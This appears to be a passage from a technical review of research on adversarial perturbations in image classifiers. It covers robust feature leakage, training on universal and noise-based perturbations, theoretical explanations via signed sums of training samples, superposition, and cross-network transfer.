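In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) proposed that the network could be learning from robust features, such as an animal's overall shape or colour. A small perturbation cannot reverse these features, but it can shift them slightly towards the target class. Over thousands of photographs, these shifts could be enough for a network to learn from.

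In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that this can happen and gave a simple example. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and a perturbation can change it by 0.1. The possible results are:

| Photograph | New label | Feature after the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | 1.1 |
| Dog | cat | −0.9 |
| Cat | dog | 0.9 |
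| Dog | dog | −1.1 |

With random targets, all four cases are equally common. The feature averages 0.1 for pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". The difference is small but has the correct sign, so a network could learn that higher values mean "cat" and then classify every ordinary photograph correctly. With fixed targets, only the two middle cases occur. The averages are then −0.9 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", so a network that relied on the feature would misclassify every ordinary photograph.

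Goh measured the leakage on CIFAR-10 by training a new linear classifier on only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier. The features were weighted sums of the pixel values, one for each class. The new classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs when trained with random targets, but only 6.81% with fixed targets. Both figures are close to those from the robust-network control.

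Goh calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because more complex robust features might leak more. Goh compares it with a total of 88%, but that is the accuracy for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage could account for at least a quarter of the improvement over guessing. However, Goh confirmed the features' robustness only for changes half as large as the perturbations in the training set, so some features may not be robust at the full size.

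Goh agrees with Engstrom and colleagues that the result for fixed targets is much harder to attribute to leakage. Engstrom and colleagues say that leakage was one of their main reasons for including the fixed-target version.

The objection also applies to newer work. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the random version on five sets of small medical images. On tissue slides with nine classes, the new network reached 59.24%, against 11% for guessing and 88.55% for a network trained on the original images. On chest X-rays with two classes, it reached 81.62%, against 50% for guessing. These figures average the accuracy over the classes, because some classes are much larger than others. They conclude that the networks must have used non-robust features alone, but an experiment with random targets can't establish that.

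But the results on altered test images make leakage a less likely explanation. When the test images were blurred, made noisy or similarly changed, the networks trained on perturbed images did only slightly better than guessing on every set except the X-rays. Robust networks usually did much better. On the tissue slides, for example, a robust network reached 45.78%, compared with 24.89% for an ordinary one. If the new networks had learned mainly from leaked robust features, they would probably have done better too.

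### Learning from ordinary mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, raised a different objection, that a new network can learn from wrong labels even when the photographs are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, and it classified 63.1% of test photographs correctly. Wallace then used it to relabel the training photographs and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A second network, trained only on these mistakes, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

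The pictures can come from a different task. Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures and their digit labels recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits. Wallace argues that the labels contain information about the first network, so the second partly copies it. This is a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers.

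Engstrom and colleagues replied that the copying works only because the first network uses features that help classify real photographs. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on such mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but there is a simpler difference between the experiments.

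Wallace's wrong labels depended on what the pictures showed, whereas Ilyas and colleagues chose their target labels at random, so without the perturbations there would have been nothing to learn. Copying also can't explain why the perturbations that Nakkiran (2019) constructed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* fool one network but are useless for training another.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* questions how widely useful the learned features are. It uses a related training set, made by changing each photograph until a network's last internal layer responds much as it does to a different photograph. Networks trained with labels learn well from these pictures. The paper also tests three other methods, which first learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and then train a simple classifier on what was learned. On CIFAR-10, the worst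 of the four methods kept 31% of the accuracy it had reached with ordinary photographs, against 79% for a set made with a robust network.

The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that work mainly when networks learn from labels. But a method that learns without labels is unlikely to pick up a faint perturbation when the photograph is so much stronger. Some of the failure may therefore come from the method rather than from a lack of class features in the perturbations.

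### Training on universal perturbations

All these experiments used perturbations made for individual photographs. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021), Park, Wei and colleagues repeated the random version with universal perturbations. Their main dataset has ten broad classes, including bird, car and fungus, each made up of six ImageNet classes.

Making a separate targeted universal perturbation for every training photograph would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used one for each batch. Universal perturbations fail on some photographs, so the researchers kept only the perturbed photographs that the classifier assigned to the target class. They reduced the image-specific training set to the same size and made sure that the new labels could not be predicted from the original ones.

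| Dataset | Size limit | Image-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet classes | ℓ2 norm of 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 norm of 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy in every case. The new networks learned something from universal perturbations, but far less than from image-specific ones. For comparison, Park and colleagues mention that a network whose inner layers keep their random starting weights can reach more than 30%, presumably with its last layer trained on correct labels.

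The 23.2% is also the highest accuracy on the test photographs from a search over several training settings, so a fresh test set might give a slightly lower figure. The same applies to the image-specific result, so this hardly affects the comparison between the two.

Image-specific perturbations are much better than universal ones for training a new network, which is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the logits. Zhang and colleagues found that universal perturbations dominate a network's response to a photograph, while the response to an image-specific perturbation shown alone has little connection with it.

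### One perturbation for more photographs

To see where the difference arises, Park and colleagues varied the number of photographs that each perturbation had to work on. With one photograph, the perturbation is image-specific, and it becomes universal as the number grows.

| Photographs per perturbation | Accuracy of the new network | Percentage points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
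| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Accuracy drops as soon as two photographs share a perturbation, stays roughly level up to eight photographs per perturbation, and then falls steeply. The runs with shared perturbations used a single set of training settings, without a search for the best one. This probably explains why the last figure is below the 23.2% in the main experiment. It may also exaggerate the first drop a little, because the 74.5% before that drop matches the best result from a search over settings.

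Two photographs that share a perturbation also share its size limit, so each gets only about half a perturbation, but this can't explain the drop in accuracy. When Park and colleagues halved the limit for image-specific perturbations from 6 to 3, accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than at the full size and far above the 57.1% for two photographs sharing a perturbation.

One suggestion is that a shared perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in each photograph. An image-specific perturbation can strengthen whatever faint signs of a bird its photograph already contains, such as a curved edge or a patch of feathery texture. These signs vary between photographs, so a new network sees many bird features. A shared perturbation can keep only what works on all its photographs, which may leave out many of these features.

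If accuracy is low because the photographs share few usable details, using more similar photographs should raise it. When Park and colleagues computed universal perturbations from photographs of a single broad class, such as dogs, accuracy rose only from 23.2% to 23.9%. With photographs of a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of terrier, it reached 27.1%. Even two photographs of the same breed differ in pose, lighting and background, so they may still share few usable details.

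### How much of the universal result is leakage?

Leakage is a more serious objection when accuracy is only 23% to 27%, since Goh got 23.5% on CIFAR-10 from robust features alone. Park and colleagues tried to limit how much leakage could explain, using the universal perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255.

They first repeated the experiment with a fixed target class for each original class, so that robust features pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to at most 19.1%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. Leakage of robust features can't explain this result, because a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing.

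Next they adapted Goh's method. They kept the weights in the inner layers of several trained networks fixed and trained only a new final layer on the universally perturbed photographs with random targets.

| Source of the fixed inner layers | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| The attacked network | 36.9% |
| Same design, different random start | 35.0% |
| VGG16 | 26.4% |
| Robust network | 22.3% |

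Park and colleagues compare the 22.3% for robust features with the 26.5% for a network trained from scratch, and conclude that leakage can't fully explain the result. The gap is small, and the two networks learned in different ways. The 36.9% and 35.0% are better comparisons because they come from the same method, and they strengthen the case for non-robust features. Even so, robust features alone raised accuracy more than 12 percentage points above guessing, so leakage may contribute a good deal to the result with random targets.

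Park and colleagues also tested larger perturbations. If a universal perturbation for "bird" consisted mainly of weak robust features, amplifying it enough should make a robust network output "bird". Amplification made ordinary networks output the target label more often, but it didn't have this effect on a robust network. The robust network did respond to a different perturbation that they had computed for it, so it wasn't resistant to all such perturbations.

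### Too little variety to learn from

A universal perturbation can strongly affect the network it was made for even if a new network trained with it has low accuracy. If every training picture labelled "bird" contains the same faint pattern, the new network can get these labels right by detecting that pattern, without learning anything that would help it recognise a real bird. When every picture has a different perturbation, the network is more likely to learn what the perturbations have in common.

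Park and colleagues reduced this problem by using many universal perturbations for each class, but they report that adding more raised accuracy only marginally. Their results for smaller groups also suggest that the number of perturbations isn't the main problem. The sixty ImageNet classes contain roughly 77,000 training photographs, so with 16 photographs per perturbation, the full set would have about 4,800 different perturbations, or 480 per class. Accuracy was still only 34.3%.

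But 480 perturbations offer little variety if they all contain nearly the same thing. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations for one class looked alike even when the computation started from different random values. Adding a penalty for similarity mostly rearranged the same shapes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had taken the low inner products between their universal perturbations as a sign of diversity, but Park and colleagues doubt that this is the right measure. For example, moving a detailed pattern a few pixels can bring its inner product with the original close to zero without changing what it depicts.

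Targeting individual kinds of bird, such as ostriches, produced clearly different perturbations, but this required a network trained to distinguish them. The network in the main experiment was trained with a single class for all birds. Park and colleagues say that making the perturbations more visually varied had a limited effect on accuracy, which suggests that lack of variety is not the whole explanation.

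The test with fixed inner layers gives better evidence that training accuracy can understate a perturbation's effect on the attacked network. Park and colleagues kept only photographs that the perturbation moved to the target class, so the attacked network's original final layer already gave the training pictures the desired label, at least before the random cropping and colour changes used in training. That final layer is right on 95.7% of ordinary photographs, but a new final layer trained on the same inner layers reached only 36.9%.

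So a final layer existed that worked well on real photographs and also fitted the perturbed pictures, but training produced one that did much worse on real photographs. The universal perturbations evidently contained too little information to distinguish the two layers. They may repeatedly activate the same few internal features, which is enough to make the attacked network classify a picture as a bird, but a new final layer trained on them learns little about the other features of real birds.

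## Can a network learn real classes from perturbations placed on pure noise?

In the training experiments so far, every perturbation was placed on a photograph. Even with random targets, a frog photograph labelled "horse" may have a real horse in the background, and the perturbation may build on it. Placing the perturbations on random noise is the strictest way to remove image content from the training set.

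### Training on perturbed noise

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, ran the experiment as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on real images.
2. Draw a noise image, with every value picked at random between −1 and 1.
3. Pick a target class at random.
4. Use PGD to compute a perturbation that pushes the classifier towards that class, and add it to the noise.
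5. Do the same with many other noise images.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed noise, with the target classes as labels.
7. Test it on real images with their correct labels.

They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing in ten categories) and CIFAR-10. For comparison, they also added perturbations to the real training images, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. One version of the attack could change only a few pixels, but by any amount. The table shows the new network's accuracy on real test images, where guessing gives about 10%.

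| Dataset | Allowed change | Real images, random targets | Real images, fixed targets | Noise, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 pixels | 28.4% | 0.7% | 33.2% |
| MNIST | ℓ2 norm of 2.0 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 | 89.1% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 35 pixels | 10.5% | 1.3% | 26.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ2 norm of 2.0 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞ norm of 0.3 | 61.4% | 22.9% | 26.2% |
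| CIFAR-10 | 150 pixels | 54.9% | 16.8% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 norm of 0.5 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 | 77.2% | 51.5% | 9.7% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the new networks learned something about digits and clothes without being trained on images of either. Since the noise and the labels were both random, what they learned must have come from the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the networks learned nothing that helped with real photographs.

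Even in the successful cases, accuracy is modest. Kumano and colleagues give only the overall figure, so an accuracy of 30% could mean that a network recognises every digit a little better than chance, or that it recognises three digits perfectly and the other seven never. They also trained on up to 1.2 million perturbed noise images for the two simpler datasets. Using more images raised the accuracy in several cases but made no significant difference in others.

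When the attack could change only a few pixels, noise was a better background than real images on both simpler datasets. The researchers suggest that 35 pixels can't overwrite a piece of clothing that fills much of the picture, while noise has no competing shape to overwrite.

Using noise does not rule out the robust feature leakage that Goh described, because a perturbation on noise can also shift a robust feature slightly towards the target class. The stricter test with fixed targets cannot be run on noise, which has no original class to contradict the label. Kumano and colleagues leave open whether the features are robust. Either way, the features come from the perturbation, not from an underlying image.

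### A boundary made of training samples

Kumano and colleagues also explained mathematically why such training can succeed. Their theory covers a network with one hidden layer that separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Its activation function φ, a leaky ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. The output weights are fixed and equal in size, but positive for half of the hidden neurons and negative for the other half.

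The theory builds on a theorem that Frei and colleagues proved in 2023 for nearly orthogonal training samples. Two images are orthogonal if their inner product is zero, meaning that multiplying their matching pixel values and adding up the results gives zero. If the samples are close enough to this and training continues indefinitely, all the neurons in the first half end up with the same weights v, up to a common scale, and all those in the second half with the same weights u. For an input z, the output is then proportional to

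φ(⟨v, z⟩) − φ(⟨u, z⟩),

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product. Because φ always rises, the output is positive exactly when ⟨v, z⟩ is larger than ⟨u, z⟩. The boundary between the classes is therefore flat, even though the network isn't linear. The theorem also shows that v − u is proportional to

q = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λₙyₙxₙ,

where each x is a training sample, y is its label and λ is a positive weight. The network labels an input by the sign of ⟨q, z⟩. In effect, it compares the input with every training sample and counts similarity to one class as positive and to the other as negative.

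The strongest ℓ2 perturbation against a flat boundary runs at a right angle to it, which is the direction of q. For a target label t and a size limit ε, it is

η = ε · t · q / ‖q‖.

The perturbation is a weighted sum of the training samples, with each sample's sign set by its label. Since the samples are nearly orthogonal, they don't cancel. Kumano and colleagues take this as support for the idea that perturbations contain class features. With equal weights and classes of equal size, q is the average of one class minus the average of the other, times a constant.

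### Two pictures with two pixels

Suppose there are two training pictures of two pixels each. Picture A, (4, 0), has a bright left pixel and the label +1, and picture B, (0, 4), has a bright right pixel and the label −1. The pictures are orthogonal and have the same length, so their weights λ are equal. The signed sum q is then proportional to (4, 0) − (0, 4) = (4, −4), and the network labels a picture by the sign of its left pixel minus its right pixel.

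With ε set to about 1.41, the perturbation towards A is (1, −1) and the perturbation towards B is (−1, 1).

| Input | Pixels | Left minus right | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | (4, 0) | 4 | A |
| Picture A + perturbation towards B | (3, 1) | 2 | A |
| Unclear picture | (2.5, 1.5) | 1 | A |
| Unclear picture + perturbation towards B | (1.5, 2.5) | −1 | B |
| Zero image + perturbation towards A | (1, −1) | 2 | A |
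| Zero image + perturbation towards B | (−1, 1) | −2 | B |

The perturbation changes the score by 2 on any picture. To reach the boundary from picture A, it would have to be twice as long, about 2.83. For N orthogonal samples of length R, the required length is R/√N. With 10,000 samples of length 4, a perturbation of length 0.04 would be enough, because it shifts every pixel in the direction that all the samples together made important.

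### The same perturbation for every input

The formula for η contains the training samples, the target and the size limit, but not the image under attack. Every image therefore gets the same perturbation, apart from its sign, so the perturbation is universal. In this simple network, the perturbation is also a class feature. It must pass the blank-image test because ⟨q, η⟩ = ε · t · ‖q‖ has the same sign as t, so the network assigns the perturbation to its target when shown it on a zero image.

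Kumano and colleagues derive the formula for an attack on the boundary. If the attacker instead follows the gradient of the network's output, there are two perturbation patterns, one for attacks on training samples from each class. Both are still weighted sums of training samples, but each gives more weight to samples from the class under attack. The experiments used these gradients because the weights λ are difficult to obtain in practice.

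Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, had already made the connection with universal perturbations. They proved that, for a similar network and nearly orthogonal samples, subtracting a small multiple of the signed sum of the training samples from one class and adding it to the other changes the label of every training sample. Their proof doesn't need a frozen output layer. They also proved that a much more robust network exists for the same data, so the weakness comes from the solutions that training favours. In experiments, the same perturbation changed the labels of almost all samples, even when there were far more samples than pixels. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) has a related result for clustered data.

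In the example, these universal perturbations are enough to train a new classifier. If we train it only on (1, −1) labelled A and (−1, 1) labelled B, the same weighted-sum rule gives it the original boundary, and it labels both original pictures correctly. But in the experiments by Park and colleagues, networks learned little from universal perturbations. This is probably because q contains the entire rule of a two-class network with a flat boundary, while a deep network with ten classes uses many features that no single pattern contains.

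### Why the noise averages out

The signed sum also explains how a network can learn from perturbed noise. Take the noise image (0.5, 0.8), give it the target A and add (1, −1), which makes (1.5, −0.2). Take another, (−0.3, −0.6), give it the target B and add (−1, 1), which makes (−1.3, 0.4). With equal weights, the new signed sum is

(1.5, −0.2) − (−1.3, 0.4) = (2.8, −0.6).

This gives picture A a score of 11.2 and picture B a score of −2.4, so both labels are right. Without the perturbations, the signed sum would be (0.8, 1.4), and both pictures would get the label A.

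The perturbations add up because each one's sign matches its label. Multiplying (−1, 1) by the label −1 gives (1, −1) again. The noise has no such link to the labels and mostly cancels. With 100 noise images, the perturbations contribute 100 to the size of each pixel's sum, while the noise typically contributes about 6. With 10,000 images, the figures are 10,000 and about 58. (Noise images with two pixels can't be nearly orthogonal, so the theorem doesn't cover this example, but the same cancellation is at work.)

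In Kumano and colleagues' general result, one part of the new network's boundary comes from the noise and the other is a positive multiple of the original boundary. They proved that, with enough pixels and enough noise images, the second part almost always outweighs the first. The new network then has at least a 99.99% probability of agreeing with the original on any given input that isn't too close to the original boundary. It can also classify all the original training samples correctly without having seen them.

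The guarantee is weaker for perturbations on real images than for perturbations on noise. An input that closely resembles a few training samples and has little in common with the rest may get a wrong label, because those samples were mislabelled in the new training set. However, in the experiments with deep networks, real images worked far better than noise under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits when the targets were random.

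The assumptions are very restrictive:

- **Orthogonality.** For samples of equal length, the cosine of the angle between any two must be at most γ³/(3N). With 60,000 training images, that is less than 1 in 180,000. Two handwritten 3s overlap far more than this.
- **Size.** The perturbation can grow only in proportion to √(d/N), where d is the number of pixel values. Attacks normally use sizes proportional to √d. With 60,000 images, the permitted size would be about 245 times smaller, ignoring constants.
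- **Number of noise images.** The guarantee for noise requires d to exceed the square of the number of noise images, and at least as many noise images as original samples. A digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, so both numbers could be at most 27.
- **The network.** It has two classes, one trainable layer and a frozen output layer, and it trains for an unlimited time.

Kumano and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 10,000 pixels and 1,000 training samples. The perturbations had a length of 0.78, about 1.4% of the length of a typical noise image. Accuracy on the original samples was 54% with 10 perturbed noise images, 65% with 100 and 99% with 10,000. With unperturbed noise, it stayed near 50%, chance level for two classes. Both the number of noise images and the overlap between samples were well outside the range the theorem covers, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on the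 theorem's strictest conditions.

The original samples in this test were also noise, with labels chosen at random. Because the samples had no real classes, the first network could only memorise which label each one had received, and the perturbations passed that information on to the new network. In this theory, "class features" means whatever the first network learned from its training set, including memorised labels.

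### Wide networks instead of orthogonal images

A second paper from the same year removes most of these restrictions. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, still study two classes and one hidden layer, and still keep the output weights fixed during training. The main changes are:

| | Theory for nearly orthogonal samples | Theory for wide networks |
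|---|---|---|
| Training samples | nearly orthogonal | any |
| Perturbation | aimed at the flat boundary | one step along the network's gradient |
| Perturbation size | proportional to √(d/N) | any |
| Training time | unlimited | any |
| Activation function | leaky ReLU | ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Number of hidden neurons | any | very large |

The new assumption is that the hidden layer is wide. With enough neurons, the network can learn by changing each neuron's weights only slightly, so for any given input, nearly every neuron stays on the same side of zero as before training. Researchers call this lazy training. It makes the network much easier to analyse because the output is almost linear in the weights.

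The required number of neurons grows with the square of the number of pixel values. MNIST images have 784 pixel values, and 784² is about 615,000, ignoring constants and the effect of training time. In practice, Kumano and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to confirm their results on artificial data.

The perturbation is again a signed sum of training samples. With the simplest loss, its direction for an image x is

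y₁Φ(x, x₁)x₁ + y₂Φ(x, x₂)x₂ + … + yₙΦ(x, xₙ)xₙ + a remainder,

and the remainder matters less as training time and the number of pixels grow. For an ordinary ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, Φ is the probability that a randomly initialised neuron is active for both images. It lies between 0 and ½ and is higher for similar images. Training samples that resemble x therefore count more, and the perturbation is no longer exactly universal. With a leaky ReLU whose γ is close to 1, Φ hardly varies, so the perturbation becomes nearly universal again.

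This generality makes the guarantee more conditional. The new network is guaranteed to agree with the original on an input only if two simplified versions of the networks give that input the same label and the input lies far enough from both of their decision boundaries. More pixels always help meet the distance requirements, but more training samples, longer training or larger perturbations help only up to a point.

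Kumano and colleagues also trained on the perturbations alone, with no background. They used artificial data and two pairs of real classes (the digits 1 and 2, and T-shirts and ankle boots), but telling two classes apart is easier than telling ten apart. If the perturbations are nearly universal, the training set consists of slight variations on one pattern and its negative, and a network may need little more to separate two classes.

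### Why CIFAR-10 may have failed

Kumano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure on CIFAR-10. Noise is very different from photographs, and a classifier trained on noise may not learn features that are useful for photographs.

Noise is unlike anything in the attacked network's training set, so the perturbations the network produces for it may not be useful for learning real classes. A deep network's gradient depends on the input, so a perturbation that makes the network classify noise as a ship may have little to do with ships in photographs. The "sea lion" perturbation that Zhang and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise failed on photographs. Adding the CIFAR-10 perturbations from the noise images to photographs would show whether they still push the attacked network towards their target classes.

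Second, the new network has to apply what it learned from noise to photographs. For CIFAR-10, the researchers used a WideResNet, a deep network that normally rescales its internal activations using averages collected during training. Averages collected from noise could be badly wrong for photographs. Recomputing the averages on unlabelled photographs before the test would be an easy way to find out how much of the failure this mismatch explains.

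The CIFAR-10 perturbations were also weaker relative to the noise. Their ℓ2 norm of 0.5 is about 1.6% of the length of a typical CIFAR-10-sized noise image, while the norm of 2.0 used for MNIST is about 12% of the length of an MNIST-sized one. Larger perturbations might have worked, but the attack that could change 150 pixels by any amount also failed, so weakness probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

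The theory suggests another possible reason. A signed sum of training images is useful if the members of a class have bright and dark areas in similar places, as centred digits and clothes do. Cats and ships vary much more in position, pose and colour, so a sum of pixels preserves less of what the images in each class share. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only such low-level features, whereas deep networks also build high-level ones. The CIFAR-10 results on real photographs, with up to 51.5% accuracy even for fixed targets, must depend on something that neither theory describes.

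### Other theories from 2025 and 2026

Several newer papers explain perturbations by superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* and related work treat this overlap as the source of the network's vulnerability to perturbations. For example, three features could be represented by arrows in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. The arrows add up to zero, so lowering the second and third features by 1 each has the same effect on the representation as raising the first by 1.

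If "sea lion" is the first feature, a perturbation could make the network respond as if to a sea lion without adding anything that belongs to one. In the theories by Kumano and colleagues, by contrast, the perturbation consists of training samples from the target class minus samples from the other class. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the data determine how a network arranges its overlapping features, and that this arrangement determines which perturbations work. The data could then shape a perturbation that contains no feature of its target class.

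The two approaches may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) trained small artificial models on perturbed inputs to make them robust. These models represented fewer features than ordinary ones, and the paper equates the dropped features with the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

Noise can also serve as the training input in subliminal learning, where one network acquires an ability from another's seemingly unrelated outputs. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, described in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a teacher network learned to classify MNIST digits. A student network then learned only to reproduce three extra teacher outputs that the teacher's training had not used. The student classified more than 50% of real digits correctly. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues studied this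 kind of training with pure Gaussian noise as the student's inputs and reported that noise works better than structured data.

This result resembles learning from perturbed noise, but here the student's noise images contain nothing about digits, so everything it learns about them comes from the teacher's outputs. The student also has to start from the same weights as the teacher. Li and colleagues explain that, with shared starting weights, training the student to match the extra outputs also moves its digit classifications towards the teacher's. In the perturbation experiments, the labels are random targets and the new network starts from its own random weights, so the information about the classes has to be in the inputs.

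## Does the class content belong to the data or to one network?

Researchers compute a "sea lion" perturbation on a particular network, so it may contain features of real sea lions or merely exploit a quirk in that network's weights. They can add the perturbation to photographs and test the altered photographs on a second network trained on the same data. The second network should also label them "sea lion" if the perturbation contains features that sea lions have in the training photographs, but not if it exploits a quirk of the first network. A perturbation that also works on a different network is said to transfer.

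Transfer is good evidence of class content only when the second network predicts the target class. The checkerboard caused wrong labels on many networks, though nobody had aimed it at a class. Failure to transfer is harder to interpret because, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, some useful features may be learnable only by certain network designs. A perturbation could then contain a real feature of sea lions that the second network never learned.

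Ilyas and colleagues tested the link between transfer and features with five network designs. They trained each on photographs that had fixed, wrong labels and perturbations computed on a ResNet-50. The designs that did better on ordinary photographs after this training were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations when trained normally. Five designs is a small sample, but shared quirks alone would not explain the result, because a quirk doesn't help a network classify ordinary photographs.

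### "Sea lion" on five networks

Zhang and colleagues computed a universal "sea lion" perturbation on each of five ImageNet networks and tested each perturbation on all five. In each cell, the first number is the share of photographs the network labelled incorrectly, and the second is the share it labelled "sea lion".

| Computed on | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | VGG19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
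| AlexNet | 90.5% / 49.6% | 54.8% / 0.01% | 60.4% / 0.13% | 58.7% / 0.09% | 47.0% / 0.02% |
| GoogLeNet | 53.3% / 0.02% | 75.5% / 62.1% | 50.5% / 0.17% | 48.8% / 0.14% | 34.9% / 0.34% |
| VGG16 | 53.7% / 0.03% | 41.3% / 0.02% | 93.6% / 82.9% | 83.0% / 13.7% | 36.7% / 0.01% |
| VGG19 | 53.7% / 0.02% | 39.8% / 0.02% | 83.4% / 44.5% | 92.5% / 75.6% | 35.4% / 0.01% |
| ResNet-152 | 54.5% / 0.03% | 42.4% / 0.07% | 55.1% / 1.63% | 55.1% / 1.05% | 80.5% / 70.2% |

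The target label, "sea lion", transferred between VGG16 and VGG19, which have nearly the same design, but far more often from VGG19 to VGG16 (44.5%) than the other way (13.7%). Between different network families, 35% to 60% of the labels were wrong, but the target label almost never appeared. The one small exception was the ResNet-152 perturbation, which produced "sea lion" on more than 1% of photographs on both VGG networks. About 0.1% of the test images show real sea lions, so a rate of 0.01% means the perturbation removed the label from most of those too, unless Zhang and colleagues left them out of the count.

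AlexNet mislabels about 42% of clean photographs, so perturbations from other networks added only about 12 percentage points to its error rate. On VGG16, which mislabels about 28%, perturbations from other families added 22 to 32 points.

All five networks were trained on the same photographs, so "sea lion" should have appeared much more often if the perturbations consisted mainly of features that any good classifier learns from ImageNet. But the cap on the training loss may have reduced transfer, because a perturbation that produces a lead of 10 logits on the attacked network may be too weak for a network that responds less strongly.

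Zhang and colleagues also compared perturbations from different networks by correlating their logits. The correlations were highest between the two VGG networks, at 0.48 and 0.55. For other pairs of networks, the correlation was little help in predicting how often a perturbation produced "sea lion". The VGG16 perturbation on AlexNet and the ResNet-152 perturbation on VGG16 both had a correlation of 0.36, but the first produced "sea lion" on 0.03% of photographs and the second on 1.63%.

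### Image-specific perturbations transfer better

Park and colleagues compared universal and image-specific perturbations using ten broad ImageNet classes. They computed both kinds on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG16 and another ResNet-18 with a different random start. To make the comparison fair, they used only perturbed photographs that the first network misclassified, and left out photographs that already showed the target class. For every target class, both new networks predicted the target more often with image-specific perturbations than with universal ones.

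Park and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations use fewer of the non-robust features that networks share. This fits their finding that new networks learn much less from universal perturbations. But differences in strength could also explain some of the gap. At the same size limit, image-specific perturbations succeeded on every photograph and universal ones on only some, so the image-specific ones probably pushed images further past the first network's decision boundary. That could make them transfer more often even if their features were no more widely shared. Comparing perturbations that give the target class the same lead on the first network would separate the two explanations.

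### Perturbations that are "just bugs"

In 2019, Nakkiran built image-specific perturbations that fool one network and almost no others. He reasoned that PGD incidentally adds features of the target class. For example, when it changes an image of a dog so that a network classifies it as a plane, it may make the picture bluer, because planes often appear against the sky, and other networks will respond to the blue too.

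To avoid this, he trained ten extra ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts. He then looked for a perturbation that minimises

L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, right label),

where f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the ten others. The perturbation has to make f predict "plane" while the others still predict "dog".

He tested the perturbations on a ResNet-18 that was not among the ten. He also repeated the training experiment of Ilyas and colleagues with fixed targets. The last two columns show how often the resulting network gave ordinary photographs the right label and how often it gave them the shifted one.

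| Perturbation | Target label on attacked network | Target label on new network | Right label after training | Shifted label after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ limit | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost as reliably as PGD's, but they rarely fooled other networks, and networks trained on the perturbed images learned from the visible shapes rather than the perturbations. He thinks PGD finds features, but that perturbations without class features, which he calls "bugs", are also abundant.

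The extra term in his loss may remove features of the target class and also strengthen features of the right class, such as those of the dog in a photograph of a dog. This is because it rewards any change that raises the other ten networks' confidence in the right label. Stronger features of the right class would make the shifted label easier to learn from the visible shapes. The effect is probably limited, because the ten networks are already confident about most clean photographs.

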